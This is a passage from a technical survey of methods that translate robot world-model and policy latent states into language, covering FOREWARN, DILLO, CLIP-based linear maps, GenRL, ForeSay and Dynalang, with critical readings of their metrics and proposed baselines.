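A latent state may carry information that a single video frame doesn't clearly show, such as an object's speed or the position of something that has left the camera's view. The camera angle can also hide differences that would be visible from elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found that their scoring model sometimes scored the worse plan higher because two outcomes looked alike from the only available camera.

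Frames also tend to leave out uncertainty. Suppose a world model predicts a 60% chance that the cup stays in the gripper. FOREWARN uses only the most likely prediction for each plan, so the decoded frames would show a secure grasp, and a caption would describe one. The latent route has the same weakness because it receives the same single prediction. Sampling several futures for each plan and captioning all of them would show the uncertainty, but there would be more captions to write and read.

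Inventions are harder to detect than omissions, because the decoder has to give every pixel some colour, even where the latent state doesn't specify what is there. Suppose the robot facing two doors imagines opening the left one. The frame must show something behind the door, and the ball was there in 90% of training episodes, so a ball is likely to appear. A caption that mentions the ball is faithful if the dynamics model included it in the predicted latent state, but a gloss if the decoder added it based on patterns in its training data. The frame would look the same in both cases. Comparing it with the output of a second decoder trained on the same episodes wouldn't show where the ball came from, since that decoder would probably draw a ball too.

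A falsely imagined success can belong to either kind. When it comes from the dynamics model, it is a real mistake in the robot's expectations, and a supervisor needs the caption to repeat it. Such mistakes are more common in captions of the chosen plans, because the system favours whichever future looks best. Suppose that all six candidate plans would fail, and that each has an independent 8.7% chance of appearing to succeed, the rate that *DreamTrue* implies for its baseline models. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is then 1 − 0.913⁶, or about 42%, in which case the system would pick such a plan and the supervisor would read that it was going to work.

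## Predicting outcomes in words from a robot policy's latent state

FOREWARN describes a future that its world model has already computed. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) uses no world model. Its system, DILLO, gives a small language model the latent state of the robot's policy and the actions the policy proposes next. The language model writes a sentence or two predicting what those actions will lead to and adds a positive or negative verdict. If the verdict is negative, the robot considers another proposal.

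A policy only has to choose actions, so it may never have predicted their consequences. The language model generates the forecast itself, and the only thing it may be translating is the policy's summary of the present.

### A teacher that sees the simulator and a student that doesn't

Pappa and colleagues used tasks from two simulated benchmarks, Meta-World and LIBERO. The three Meta-World tasks were getting a ball into a goal, sweeping an object to a target and opening a drawer. The LIBERO tasks came from five suites of manipulation tasks, one of which contains 90. The policies act in chunks of 20 simulation steps. To get realistic failures, the researchers added random noise to a competent policy's observations, so that it acted on inaccurate information about its situation and drifted off course.

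A large VLM, the teacher, then received the video and the simulator's exact positions and orientations, described what each chunk had led to, and labelled it positive or negative. The student, a Gemma 3 model with 1 or 4 billion parameters, receives neither the video nor the simulator data. It learns to produce the teacher's description and label from the policy's latent state, z, and the proposed actions, a. Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's output is called distillation.

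Two small trained networks, called projectors, connect the policy to the student. One converts the latent state and the other converts the actions into the kind of vectors a language model normally receives for words. Each policy architecture has its own latent code, so a new architecture needs newly trained projectors.

Training has three stages. The first two train the student to write descriptions, and the third keeps that objective and adds a separate output for the verdict. In the usual form for such losses, with w₁, w₂, … for the teacher's words, c for its verdict (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and ĉ for the student's probability of a positive verdict, they are

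- stages 1 and 2: L_text = −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, z, a)
- stage 3: L_text + λ L_verdict, where L_verdict = −c log ĉ − (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)

and λ sets the weight of the verdict.

As in FOREWARN, training the student on descriptions of what actually happened can teach it to correct errors in the latent state instead of reporting them. Here, the student might do this by recognising the effects of noise on a latent state, since noisy runs fail more often.

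### Is the latent state enough?

Pappa and colleagues propose what they call the Latent Sufficiency Hypothesis: a trained policy's latent state and its planned actions already contain enough information to anticipate the outcome. With y for the outcome and s for the full state of the simulator before the actions, one way to write this is

p(y | z, a) = p(y | z, a, s).

Someone who knows the latent state and the planned actions would not predict the outcome any better if they also saw exactly where everything is.

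A good policy doesn't guarantee that its latent state contains enough information to predict outcomes. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as π\*-sufficient if any two states it maps to the same code have the same optimal policy. It is Q\*-sufficient if those states also agree on the value of every action, including bad ones. Q\*-sufficiency implies π\*-sufficiency, but the reverse doesn't hold.

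Suppose a cup stands either in the middle of a table or at its edge. The best action in both cases is to grasp it from above, so a policy could represent both with the same latent state and still act perfectly. But a sideways push is harmless in the middle and breaks the cup at the edge. No student could distinguish the harmful push from the harmless one using that latent state, and DILLO's purpose is to reject bad actions. Trained networks often retain more information than their task requires, so the problem may be mild in practice, but this has to be measured for each policy.

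### Two ways of scoring a description

One of the paper's measures compares a description with the true motion. A parser uses keywords to fill up to eight slots: the gripper's direction along three axes, whether it is approaching the object, the object's direction along three axes, and its progress towards the target. The score is the proportion of filled slots that match the simulator. Slots for anything the description doesn't mention are left out, so a student can omit the hard parts without lowering its score.

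For the other measure, a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, splits the teacher's description into separate facts. The student's text scores 1 for each fact it fully supports, 0.5 for each it partly supports and 0 for each it contradicts, and the measure is the average of these scores. If the teacher stated four facts and the student's text fully supported two, partly supported one and contradicted one, the result would be 0.625. An invented detail that contradicts none of the teacher's facts does not lower the score.

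The table compares the 4-billion-parameter student with two uses of an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. In one, Gemma predicts the outcome from the current observation and three worked examples. In the other, it also receives the real future observation and only has to describe what changed.

| Task or suite | Motion: DILLO | Motion: prediction | Motion: real future | Facts: DILLO | Facts: prediction | Facts: real future |
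|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.626 | 0.504 | 0.361 | 0.425 |
| Sweep-Into | 0.554 | 0.630 | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.391 | 0.364 |
| Drawer-Open | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.609 | 0.628 | 0.497 | 0.252 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.710 | 0.422 | 0.905 | 0.830 | 0.487 | 0.816 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.877 | 0.723 | 0.519 | 0.684 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.902 | 0.758 | 0.545 | 0.792 |
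| LIBERO-10 | 0.686 | 0.449 | 0.867 | 0.797 | 0.493 | 0.777 |
| LIBERO-90 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.713 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.713 |

Captioning the real future scores higher than DILLO on motion in every row except Drawer-Open, but DILLO scores higher on the teacher's facts in every row except LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-90. Compared with a captioner of its own size, the 1-billion-parameter student scores higher on motion in six of the eight rows and on facts in all eight.

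The correct labels for this measure are calculated from the current and future observations, so a program that subtracted one set of coordinates from the other would get every direction right. The captioner had those coordinates in its prompt, along with the rule that a falling x means left, and still scored 0.609 on Drawer-Open, so it was evidently bad at using them. Pappa and colleagues read this result as a sign that the latent state is a better basis for prediction than the future observation itself, which can't be right for this measure.

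The comparison with Gemma's predictions is also weak evidence that the latent state helped, because DILLO had other advantages that could each explain the gap. DILLO had the planned actions and had trained on thousands of words in the teacher's style, while Gemma had no actions and only three examples. Even so, Gemma beat the 4-billion-parameter DILLO on motion in Sweep-Into, both with three examples and with none (0.687).

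Some of the LIBERO figures may also be misprinted. All eight LIBERO-90 scores, four for each model size, are the same to three decimal places under both measures. A third measure compares the directions in the student's text with those in the teacher's text rather than with the true motion, yet all 40 of its values for the five LIBERO suites are identical to the motion scores. Different measures are unlikely to agree this exactly. Until someone recomputes the scores, the Meta-World rows are the safer evidence on motion. In those rows, the 4-billion-parameter DILLO averages 0.615, compared with 0.593 for Gemma with no examples.

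### What people made of the forecasts

Ten annotators with PhD-level backgrounds in robotics and computer vision rated descriptions from 120 episodes, half from each benchmark. They saw the task, the description and images from before and after the actions. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.62 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.09, so the typical description was fairly accurate, but many weren't.

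The annotators also judged whether each outcome was positive or negative. On Meta-World, where the sample was balanced between the two, DILLO's judgments matched theirs 84.1% of the time. On LIBERO, DILLO matched the reference labels 72.1% of the time and the annotators matched them 69.5% of the time. Pappa and colleagues conclude that DILLO is a more reliable safety signal than human visual inspection alone.

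But the reference labels came from the teacher, and DILLO was trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, so it would also beat the annotators if it had copied the teacher's mistakes. The 2.6-point difference is also tiny, equal to between one and two of the 60 episodes. (None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of episodes out of 60, so the researchers may have excluded some or counted individual ratings.) It is more worrying that people disagreed with the teacher's labels on three outcomes in ten. Either the images didn't show enough to judge by, or the teacher's criteria for a good outcome differ from a person's.

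### Refusing bad proposals

DILLO steers the robot by rejection sampling with up to five candidates. The policy proposes a chunk of actions, and the student evaluates it. If the evaluation is negative, the robot rejects the chunk and the policy samples another.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task, and how often the student's verdict matched the reference label.

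| Task or suite | Policy alone | With DILLO-1B | Verdicts right, 1B | With DILLO-4B | Verdicts right, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 65.0 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Sweep-Into | 80.0 | 90.0 | 97.7 | 85.0 | 92.1 |
| Drawer-Open | 75.0 | 70.0 | 80.6 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 82.0 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 81.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 73.0 | 86.7 |
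| LIBERO-10 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 88.6 | 74.0 | 92.5 |
| LIBERO-90 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 85.7 |

The paper reports an average verdict accuracy of 91.4% for DILLO-4B, but this covers only the three Meta-World tasks. The model averages 86.7% on the five LIBERO suites. The abstract reports an average gain in task success of 9.3 percentage points, which matches the average when the better of the two students is used for each task or suite and LIBERO-90 is excluded. DILLO-4B alone has an average gain of 7.0 points across all eight tasks and suites.

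Each task had 20 episodes, so on Meta-World one episode accounts for 5 points, and the largest gains, of 15 points, amount to three episodes. The smaller LIBERO suites have ten tasks each, or 200 episodes, so the 10-point gain on LIBERO-10 is better supported. DILLO-1B also shortened the average episode on that suite from 390 simulation steps to 250.

Steering with either student made the robot slightly worse on LIBERO-90. Pappa and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks, which they think requires more training data. The students' verdicts were about as accurate on LIBERO-90 as elsewhere. DILLO-1B was right 86.9% of the time there but lowered the robot's performance by 2.8 points, while on LIBERO-Spatial it was right only 77.8% of the time but raised performance by 6 points. Accuracy on recorded chunks is evidently a poor predictor of how much steering will help.

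Part of the reason may be how often the policy proposes something good. Suppose the student's verdicts are right 90% of the time for good and bad proposals alike. If half the proposals are good, 90% of those the student accepts are good. If only one in ten is good, the student accepts nine good and nine bad proposals out of every hundred, so half of what the robot carries out is bad. Refusing a candidate also changes little if all five are nearly the same.

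DILLO takes 0.26 seconds per decision with the smaller student and 0.38 with the larger, including the policy's own 10 milliseconds. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds on a more powerful graphics card. Most of the saving must come from using a smaller language model and giving it less to do, because FOREWARN's world model took very little of the 3.7 seconds. Pappa and colleagues instead credit the saving to avoiding visual simulation.

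Ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, showed that both the staged training and the practice in writing descriptions improved steering. A plain classifier that learned the teacher's verdicts from the same kind of input didn't steer reliably. In FOREWARN, by contrast, a classifier matched the narrations on familiar tasks. A description gives the student much more information about each training example than one positive or negative label does, so writing descriptions plausibly helps it learn. But Pappa and colleagues say that the results "do not establish that natural-language generation is strictly necessary".

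### What a student given only the actions would show

None of the reported ablations removes the latent state. The student also always receives the planned actions, and much of the description can be inferred from those actions alone.

In Meta-World, the gripper's movement can be predicted almost completely from a chunk of actions. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes each action as four numbers. Three are the desired displacement of the gripper along the three axes, and the fourth sets the position of its fingers. Adding up the displacements over a chunk shows whether the gripper will go left or right, forward or backward, and up or down, unless something blocks it.

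A motion score of 0.5 to 0.7 is hard to interpret until someone runs a baseline program that reads off those directions and always adds that the object remains stationary. In any chunk where the arm moves as commanded and the object stays put, this program would fill six slots correctly. Its output would include nothing about approaching the object or about the target, but the parser ignores omissions, so the program would score 1.0. It would do badly whenever the object moves, so its average depends on how often that happens.

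The actions may also carry information about the object, because the policy chose them based on observations of it. If a competent policy moves the gripper left and down and then closes it, there is probably something to grasp on the lower left. A student model trained only on the actions could learn to write "the gripper approaches the object" from such movements, without being given the object's position.

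Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) used a baseline of this kind in *Shifting the Baseline* to test agents that follow written directions through images of real homes. They retrained one agent without the images or the directions, leaving it only its previous action and a list of the moves available. In unfamiliar homes it reached the destination 17.1% of the time, which beat the published baseline's 16.3% and came close to the full agent's 19.6%. With a training method that let the agents explore more, the full agent reached 21.8% and the action-only agent fell to 3.2%. The agent therefore gained little from the images and directions under the first training method but depended on them under the second.

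For DILLO, researchers could measure what the latent state adds to the actions by following the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues. They would train a second student on the same descriptions and actions, but with a constant in place of the latent state. The gain from the latent state is the difference in log loss between the two students. Researchers should calculate this gain separately for each slot, because the actions nearly determine the gripper's direction but not the object's motion, and an average would mix the two.

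If the gain were near zero for every slot, the Latent Sufficiency Hypothesis might still be true, but for the uninteresting reason that the actions alone are sufficient. A large gain on whether the gripper is approaching the object would suggest that the student model gets the object's position from the latent state. That would be less impressive for a policy that receives Meta-World's standard observation, a list of 39 numbers that includes the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, because the policy doesn't have to work out their positions from pixels.

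A large gain would show that the latent state helps, but the hypothesis also claims that it is sufficient. To test that, researchers would have to train a third student that also receives the simulator's true state, and see whether its loss fell further. If the third student did much better, the policy's latent state would be missing something that matters for the outcome, such as the cup's position at the edge of the table. Gemma's scores can't replace this test, because Gemma had neither the students' training nor the actions.

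### Forecasts that sound like reasons

Pappa and colleagues built the student to "predict semantic outcomes", but a correct prediction doesn't explain why the policy proposed the actions. For example, "The gripper will miss the handle" may be true whether the policy misjudged the distance or was aiming at something else.

The student's text often describes more than an outcome, though. In one LIBERO example, it describes the gripper moving towards a stove's controls, "indicating intent to engage with the system for activating the stove". The student learned this style from the teacher, which wrote its descriptions after watching the video. A supervisor could easily take the phrase as a report of the robot's goal.

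The Meta-World policies had no language input, but the LIBERO policies receive their task as a written instruction, so their latent states may carry traces of its wording. A student that mentions the stove might be recovering the instruction from the latent state or inferring the goal from where the gripper is heading. Pairing the latent state from a "turn on the stove" episode with actions from an episode about a bowl would help separate the two. If the student still wrote about the stove, the word would have come from the latent state. That still wouldn't show that the stove was the reason for the movement, because the actions in that test would come from the bowl episode.

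The robot refuses a chunk because of the verdict, but the sentence beside the verdict may not describe what produced it. To test this, researchers could alter the latent state so that the sentence changes from "moves towards the drawer" to "moves away from the drawer", and check whether the verdict also changes. If it didn't, a supervisor reading the sentence would misunderstand why the robot refused.

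## Mapping latent states into a shared space of images and text

To learn to describe a robot, DILLO's student model needed a teacher model's descriptions of thousands of that robot's movements. A translator doesn't need such descriptions if it uses a model that already links images to text. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of dimensions. Training pulled the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that both vectors normally have length 1, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is high when the sentence fits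 the image.

An agent's latent states belong to a different space, but the agent and CLIP can process the same images. For each of N camera frames, let zᵢ be the agent's latent state and eᵢ CLIP's vector for the frame. A linear map from one space to the other consists of a matrix W and an offset b, and least squares chooses the pair that minimises

(1/N) Σ ‖W zᵢ + b − eᵢ‖².

Nobody has to write a caption for this. Once W and b are fixed, a new latent state z can be compared with any sentence t, whose CLIP vector is uₜ:

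score(z, t) = cos(W z + b, uₜ).

The translation is the candidate sentence with the highest score.

### A confident answer about a missing ball

Suppose the robot facing two doors now has the ball in plain view, but its latent state still doesn't record where the ball is. The latent state is a single number, z, which is 1 when the left door is open and −1 when the right door is. A simplified CLIP space has two coordinates, one for which door is open and one for which door the ball is next to, with left positive in both. Every image has a vector of the form (±0.71, ±0.71). Each door is open in half of the fitting images, and the ball is by the left door in 90% of them, whichever door is open.

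Least squares sets the first coordinate to 0.71z. The second can't depend on z, which carries no information about the ball, so the best fit is the average:

0.9 × 0.71 − 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.57.

When the left door is open, the latent state therefore maps to (0.71, 0.57), which has length 0.91. The cosines are:

- "the left door is open", at (1, 0): 0.78
- "the ball is by the left door", at (0, 1): 0.62
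- "the ball is by the right door", at (0, −1): −0.62

If the candidates are the two sentences about the ball, the translator always selects the one that places it by the left door, even when the ball is by the right door. CLIP multiplies cosines by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the translator would give that sentence a probability close to 1 even though the latent state doesn't contain the ball's location.

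Subtracting the average mapped vector solves this particular problem, because it leaves (0.71, 0), which has a cosine of zero with both sentences. But suppose that in 90% of the fitting images the ball had been by whichever door was open. The second coordinate would then be 0.57z. Its average would already be zero, so the subtraction wouldn't change it, and the map would predict the ball's position from the door, just as a translator could predict it from the wall's colour.

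### Reading image encoders through CLIP

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) used such maps to interpret image encoders trained without text. They fitted each map on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object classes. They kept the maps linear because a more flexible map might change the meaning of its input.

The results varied with the concept:

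- On a choice between 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, encoders that had never received a class label were right 85% of the time.
- Most encoders were better than CLIP itself at recognising colours.
- Most were barely better than chance at reading digits.
- For 28 attributes of objects, the scores from one encoder had an average AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

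A map could do well on some concepts by recognizing the object and relying on what usually goes with it. The class that best matched "red food" was the American lobster, which might mean only that the encoder recognized lobsters. But among the lobster pictures, the uncooked ones scored lowest, so the encoder's vectors evidently contained some information about color too.

The failure on digits is harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders never learned what distinguishes one digit from another. But the map was fitted on ImageNet photographs, in which digits matter little, so a poor score may instead mean that the map failed to preserve information the encoder had. Similarly, V-JEPA-LM couldn't report the speed of a video until its training included questions about speed.

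The method also requires someone to guess which concepts to test. To avoid this, the researchers passed mapped vectors to a caption generator based on GPT-2. They tried it on the vectors that three classifiers use to recognise each ImageNet class, and human judges found the one-word captions relevant in 92–95% of cases. This was an easy test because each vector stood for a single kind of object, whereas an agent's latent state has to represent a whole scene.

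*LatentLens* (2026) points out that older methods for reading the vectors inside language models are similarly restricted, because they can only choose descriptions from the model's own vocabulary. It proposes comparing the vectors with natural-language descriptions instead.

### Passing image vectors into a language model

A year earlier, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, had skipped the shared space altogether. They passed an encoder's vectors through one linear layer into the input of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and let it write a caption. Only the linear layer learned anything, using a dataset of about three million captioned images. (FOREWARN's linear adapter has the same form, but there the language model was fine-tuned too.)

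The encoders differed in how much language their training involved. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, NF-ResNet to assign images to named classes, and CLIP to match images with captions. The caption score, CIDEr-D, measures overlap with human-written captions and gives more weight to informative words. The last column shows accuracy on questions about pictures after four worked examples.

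| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Animal named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | Class names | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| No image | – | – | – | 37.0% |

CLIP's vectors improved the score on the questions by only about three percentage points over the no-latent control in the bottom row, and BEIT's vectors lowered it. The captions are more informative about what the vectors conveyed. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually closely related to the right one, about as closely as in CLIP's mistakes. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT's vectors conveyed coarse visual properties, such as whether an animal was furry or lived in the sea, but not the distinctions that English marks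 with separate nouns.

The encoders also differed in architecture and in how many vectors they passed to GPT-J, so comparing two versions of BEIT is cleaner. Further training on image classification raised BEIT's caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's.

Like BEIT, a robot that learns only from pixels and rewards has not been trained on language. A linear map might convey that the robot's gripper is holding something small and round, but the language model would have to supply the noun. Merullo and colleagues call a related problem "LM runoff", in which GPT-J, when captioning an image of a beach, may add that someone is building a sandcastle. Such invented details are more likely to come from the language model than from the linear map, which has little capacity to add them.

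### GenRL: from sentences to latent states

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, linked a shared space to the world model of an agent, mainly in order to give it instructions. Their system turns a sentence such as "stand on one foot" into a sequence of latent states for the agent to aim at. It needs no descriptions of the agent's behaviour and has four parts:

- **World model:** a model similar to Dreamer, whose encoder, q, computes a latent state sₜ from each frame xₜ.
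- **Video-language model:** InternVideo2, already trained and kept fixed, which turns either eight frames or a sentence into a vector e.
- **Connector:** a recurrent network, p, that predicts the latent states from e. Its loss is Σ KL[p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, e) ‖ sg(q(sₜ | xₜ))], where sg again blocks the gradient.
- **Aligner:** a network, f, that makes sentence vectors usable by the connector.

The aligner is necessary because of the modality gap. In spaces like CLIP's, images and sentences occupy separate regions, even when they match. The connector has learned only from vectors of videos, so a sentence's vector is unfamiliar to it. With paired sentences and videos, the aligner could learn to move one to the other. Without them, the researchers add random noise to a video's vector, eᵥ, and train the aligner to undo it:

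L = ‖eᵥ − f(eᵥ + noise)‖².

The hope is that a matching sentence lies close enough to the video for the aligner to treat the gap as more noise. On a scale where 0 is a random policy's performance and 1 is an expert's, the average was 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it.

The policy learns from imagined states. Its reward for each one is the cosine similarity between a linear projection of that state and the same projection of the corresponding target. On 14 tasks whose behaviour was in the training data, the agents averaged 0.80.

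GenRL translates words into latent states, but the paper doesn't use it to translate latent states into words. The world model's decoder can display the target states as video, which lets a person check how the system has interpreted a sentence before any policy learns from it.

The other part is the "reversed connector" in a comparison system called WM-CLIP. This four-layer network maps latent states to InternVideo2 vectors and is trained to minimise squared error. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare its output with the instruction's vector by cosine similarity, but only to calculate a reward. Policies trained on that reward averaged 0.70 on the same 14 tasks, so the cosines must have tracked the agent's behaviour fairly well. Ranking a list of sentences by the same cosine would turn the system into a translator without further training.

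The researchers had to adjust the wording of their instructions to suit InternVideo2, which is biased towards human activities, so they used "praying" for sitting on the knees. A translator that chose from these instructions might therefore report that a kneeling robot was praying. InternVideo2 also had trouble distinguishing forward flips from backward ones, so the translator would too.

The modality gap matters less for ranking sentences than for generating targets, because a shift that affects all sentences alike hardly changes which one scores highest. Adding the aligner to WM-CLIP raised its average only from 0.67 to 0.68. But the gap does make the size of a cosine hard to interpret, so it's hard to tell when even the best sentence is a poor fit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also maps vision models linearly into CLIP's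 space, reduces the gap by centring the image vectors and the concept vectors on their means.

### Reading imagined futures

For a simple map to work on video, videos that are close together in the encoder's space should have similar descriptions. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, tested this on 1,024 videos. They found each video's ten nearest neighbours in a video encoder's space and in the space of a language model given only the captions, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Chance would give about 1%. With one frame and one caption per video, the best image encoder reached about 21%. With more frames and captions, the best overlap was close to 40%, even though the video encoder was trained without text.

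Two of their findings are less encouraging for world models. The latent states of video generators aligned only weakly with text. Language models also tended to represent "a red square appears after a blue square" as most similar to the same sentence with the colours swapped. This matters because a supervisor would want a translator to distinguish "the cup slips after the gripper closes" from "the gripper closes after the cup slips".

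*ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reads a robot's predicted futures in this way. In simulation, a robot arm had to put an object into a basket without disturbing anything else. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of actions, predicted an outcome for each of 500 possible motions. A two-layer network then mapped each prediction into the space of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Like the linear maps, this nonlinear network learned from images alone.

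At each step, GPT-6 Luna looked at the current camera image and wrote a sentence s describing the desired next frame, along with a contrasting sentence s′. If v is the mapped prediction, its score is

S = v · (uₛ − uₛ′).

Subtracting the contrast removes whatever raises both scores equally. Replacing the contrast with a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of the milk", cut safe placements from 214 to 101 out of 264.

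To check the scores against actual outcomes, the researchers reset the simulator to the same moment and carried out many of the motions. A fixed pair of phrases, contrasting "far above the basket" with "at the bottom of the basket", ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.695. GPT-6 Luna's sentences reached 0.82 at identifying motions that carried the object over the obstacles without touching them. They were better at predicting where the object would end up (0.816) than whether it would touch an obstacle on the way (0.705), which makes sense because the method compares sentences with a single predicted frame.

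Using these scores, the robot placed the object safely in 84.1% of trials. GPT-6 Luna did so in 38.3% when it chose the motions without seeing the predictions. Shuffling the scores among the motions reduced safe placements from 35 to 5 out of 45, so the robot's choices relied on the scores.

It is less certain whether the scores were faithful to the predictions. Xie and colleagues trained the network partly by pairing V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions with SigLIP's vectors for the frames that actually followed, so the network could learn to correct mistaken predictions, as FOREWARN's narrator could. As with DILLO, a baseline given only the motions would be useful, since ranking the motions by how far they lift the object might predict "far above the basket" nearly as well.

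ForeSay's task is also easier than translation. It ranks many futures against one pair of sentences, so a constant offset like the one in the ball example raises every future's score by about the same amount and has little effect on the ranking. A supervisor who wants to know what one future contains has to rank many sentences against it, and the offset can then change which sentence scores highest.

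In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained their world model to predict directly in the space of a frozen video-language model, so they did not need to fit a map between the two. The video-language model's final layers could then compare a predicted future with an instruction. Choosing among 12 motions, the system completed 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and images. Without the predictor it completed 9%, about what random choice would give. When the researchers instead generated video with a different world model and encoded it, the system completed 17%, which suggests that predicting pixels first can reduce success.

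Replacing the predictions with the real future tested how well the shared space could work at best. Success was 93% with the chosen model, 33% with a smaller version of it and 0% with a CLIP-style video encoder. The shared space can therefore cause a poor translation even when the prediction is perfect.

### What a picture-based map leaves out

The main argument for a linear map is that it can only rescale and add up the values in the latent state, plus a constant. Given separate counts of tables and chairs, it could not compute whether they were equal, though a more capable decoder might. So when information can be recovered with a linear map, the latent state probably contained it, or something correlated with it, in an accessible form.

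The fitting loss measures only how well the map reproduces CLIP's vector for a picture. An agent's latent state may also hold the reward it expects or the action it is about to take, which the frame doesn't show and captions rarely mention. The map gives no weight to any part of the latent state that doesn't help predict the picture's vector. A map from 2,048 numbers to 512 also leaves at least 1,536 independent directions in which the latent state can change without affecting the translation.

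The agent's action may depend on directions in latent space that the map ignores. *LCLA* (2026), which maps a vision-language model's output into the latent space of a navigation policy, warns that two latent states can be close together and still lead to very different actions. If shifting a latent state along an ignored direction changes the action, the translation is missing something the agent relied on.

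Even when two models represent the same things in similar ways, those representations may affect their outputs differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most strongly promotes each word or image class. A rotation fitted on some words mapped other words' directions from one language model to another, where they had similar effects. Directions mapped from a language model into an image classifier trained without text had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions. The hidden states of vision models trained without labels aligned with those of language models, but these directions did not appear to align. Murphy and Brostow didn't test robot policies, whose motor commands have even less to do with words.

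*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) found that vectors from a model trained to imitate behaviour aligned strongly with those of several language models, but only moderately with CLIP's. A language model's space might therefore suit a policy's latent states better than CLIP's. But a text-only language model can't encode the robot's camera frames, so fitting the map would require someone to supply sentences.

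## Training world models to predict or pass through language

Most of the translators described so far work on agents that have already finished training. Designers can also use language during training, which changes the latent state. Das and colleagues wanted to examine the agent as it was, so they blocked the gradient from their question decoder to prevent this change. A designer who wants an agent that is easy to describe would instead want language to shape its latent state.

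One option is to add a loss that trains the world model to predict text along with everything else. This can make the latent state describable, but the policy can still use parts of that state that the text doesn't describe. The other option is a text bottleneck, where the agent's observations can affect its predictions and actions only through text. However, training may give the words meanings that an English reader doesn't share.

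### Dynalang: one token per time step

In *Learning to Model the World With Language*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2024) extended DreamerV3 into Dynalang, an agent that takes in text while it acts. At each time step, Dynalang receives one camera frame, x, and one token, l, which is a word or part of a word. A sentence of seven tokens therefore takes seven steps to arrive. When there is no text, the token is blank.

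The encoder compresses the frame and the token into a single summary, z. The decoder reconstructs both from the latent state, along with the reward r and a flag c for whether the episode continues. With CE for cross-entropy, the log loss on the correct value, the loss for one step is

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + CE(l̂, l) + CE(r̂, r) + CE(ĉ, c) + 0.1 max(1, KL[z ‖ sg(ẑ)]) + 0.5 max(1, KL[sg(z) ‖ ẑ]).

As in Dreamer, ẑ is the summary that the model predicts before the new observation arrives.

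The text loss, CE(l̂, l), only requires the latent state to record the token that has just come in, so on its own it would train the model to repeat its input. The term that trains ẑ to match z matters more for translation, because predicting the next summary includes predicting the next token, and what the agent has seen can help it do so. For example, an agent that has seen plates in the kitchen can better predict how a sentence about the plates will end.

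Like Dreamer's, the policy learns from imagined rollouts, which never run the text decoder.

Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in four simulated settings:

- **HomeGrid** is a house with three rooms and 38 tasks, in which the agent sees only the 3-by-3 squares around it. Besides its tasks, it can receive hints about where objects are, which action opens a bin, or when to turn around. Hints raised Dynalang's score but lowered that of R2D2, an agent without a world model.
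- **Messenger** is a game whose manual explains which characters to seek or avoid. Only Dynalang made real progress on the hardest of its three stages.
- **VLN-CE** has 10,819 written instructions for walking through scans of real homes. Dynalang followed more of them than R2D2 did, but fewer than specialised systems.
- **LangRoom** rewards the agent for answering questions such as "what color is the ball?". Dynalang learned to walk to the ball before answering. With 10,000 possible words instead of 15, it learned nothing until the researchers steered its choice of words towards those its world model predicted.

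The comparison with R2D2 isn't entirely even. On HomeGrid, Dynalang had 281 million parameters and R2D2 had 27 million, and each score comes from two training runs. A larger R2D2 did no better, though, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

### From a sentence to an imagined room, and back

To show what the world model had learned, Lin and colleagues gave it a sentence and decoded the resulting rollout. After "the bottle is in the living room", the model predicted that the bottle would appear in the last corner of that room. After "get the bottle", it predicted a reward for picking it up.

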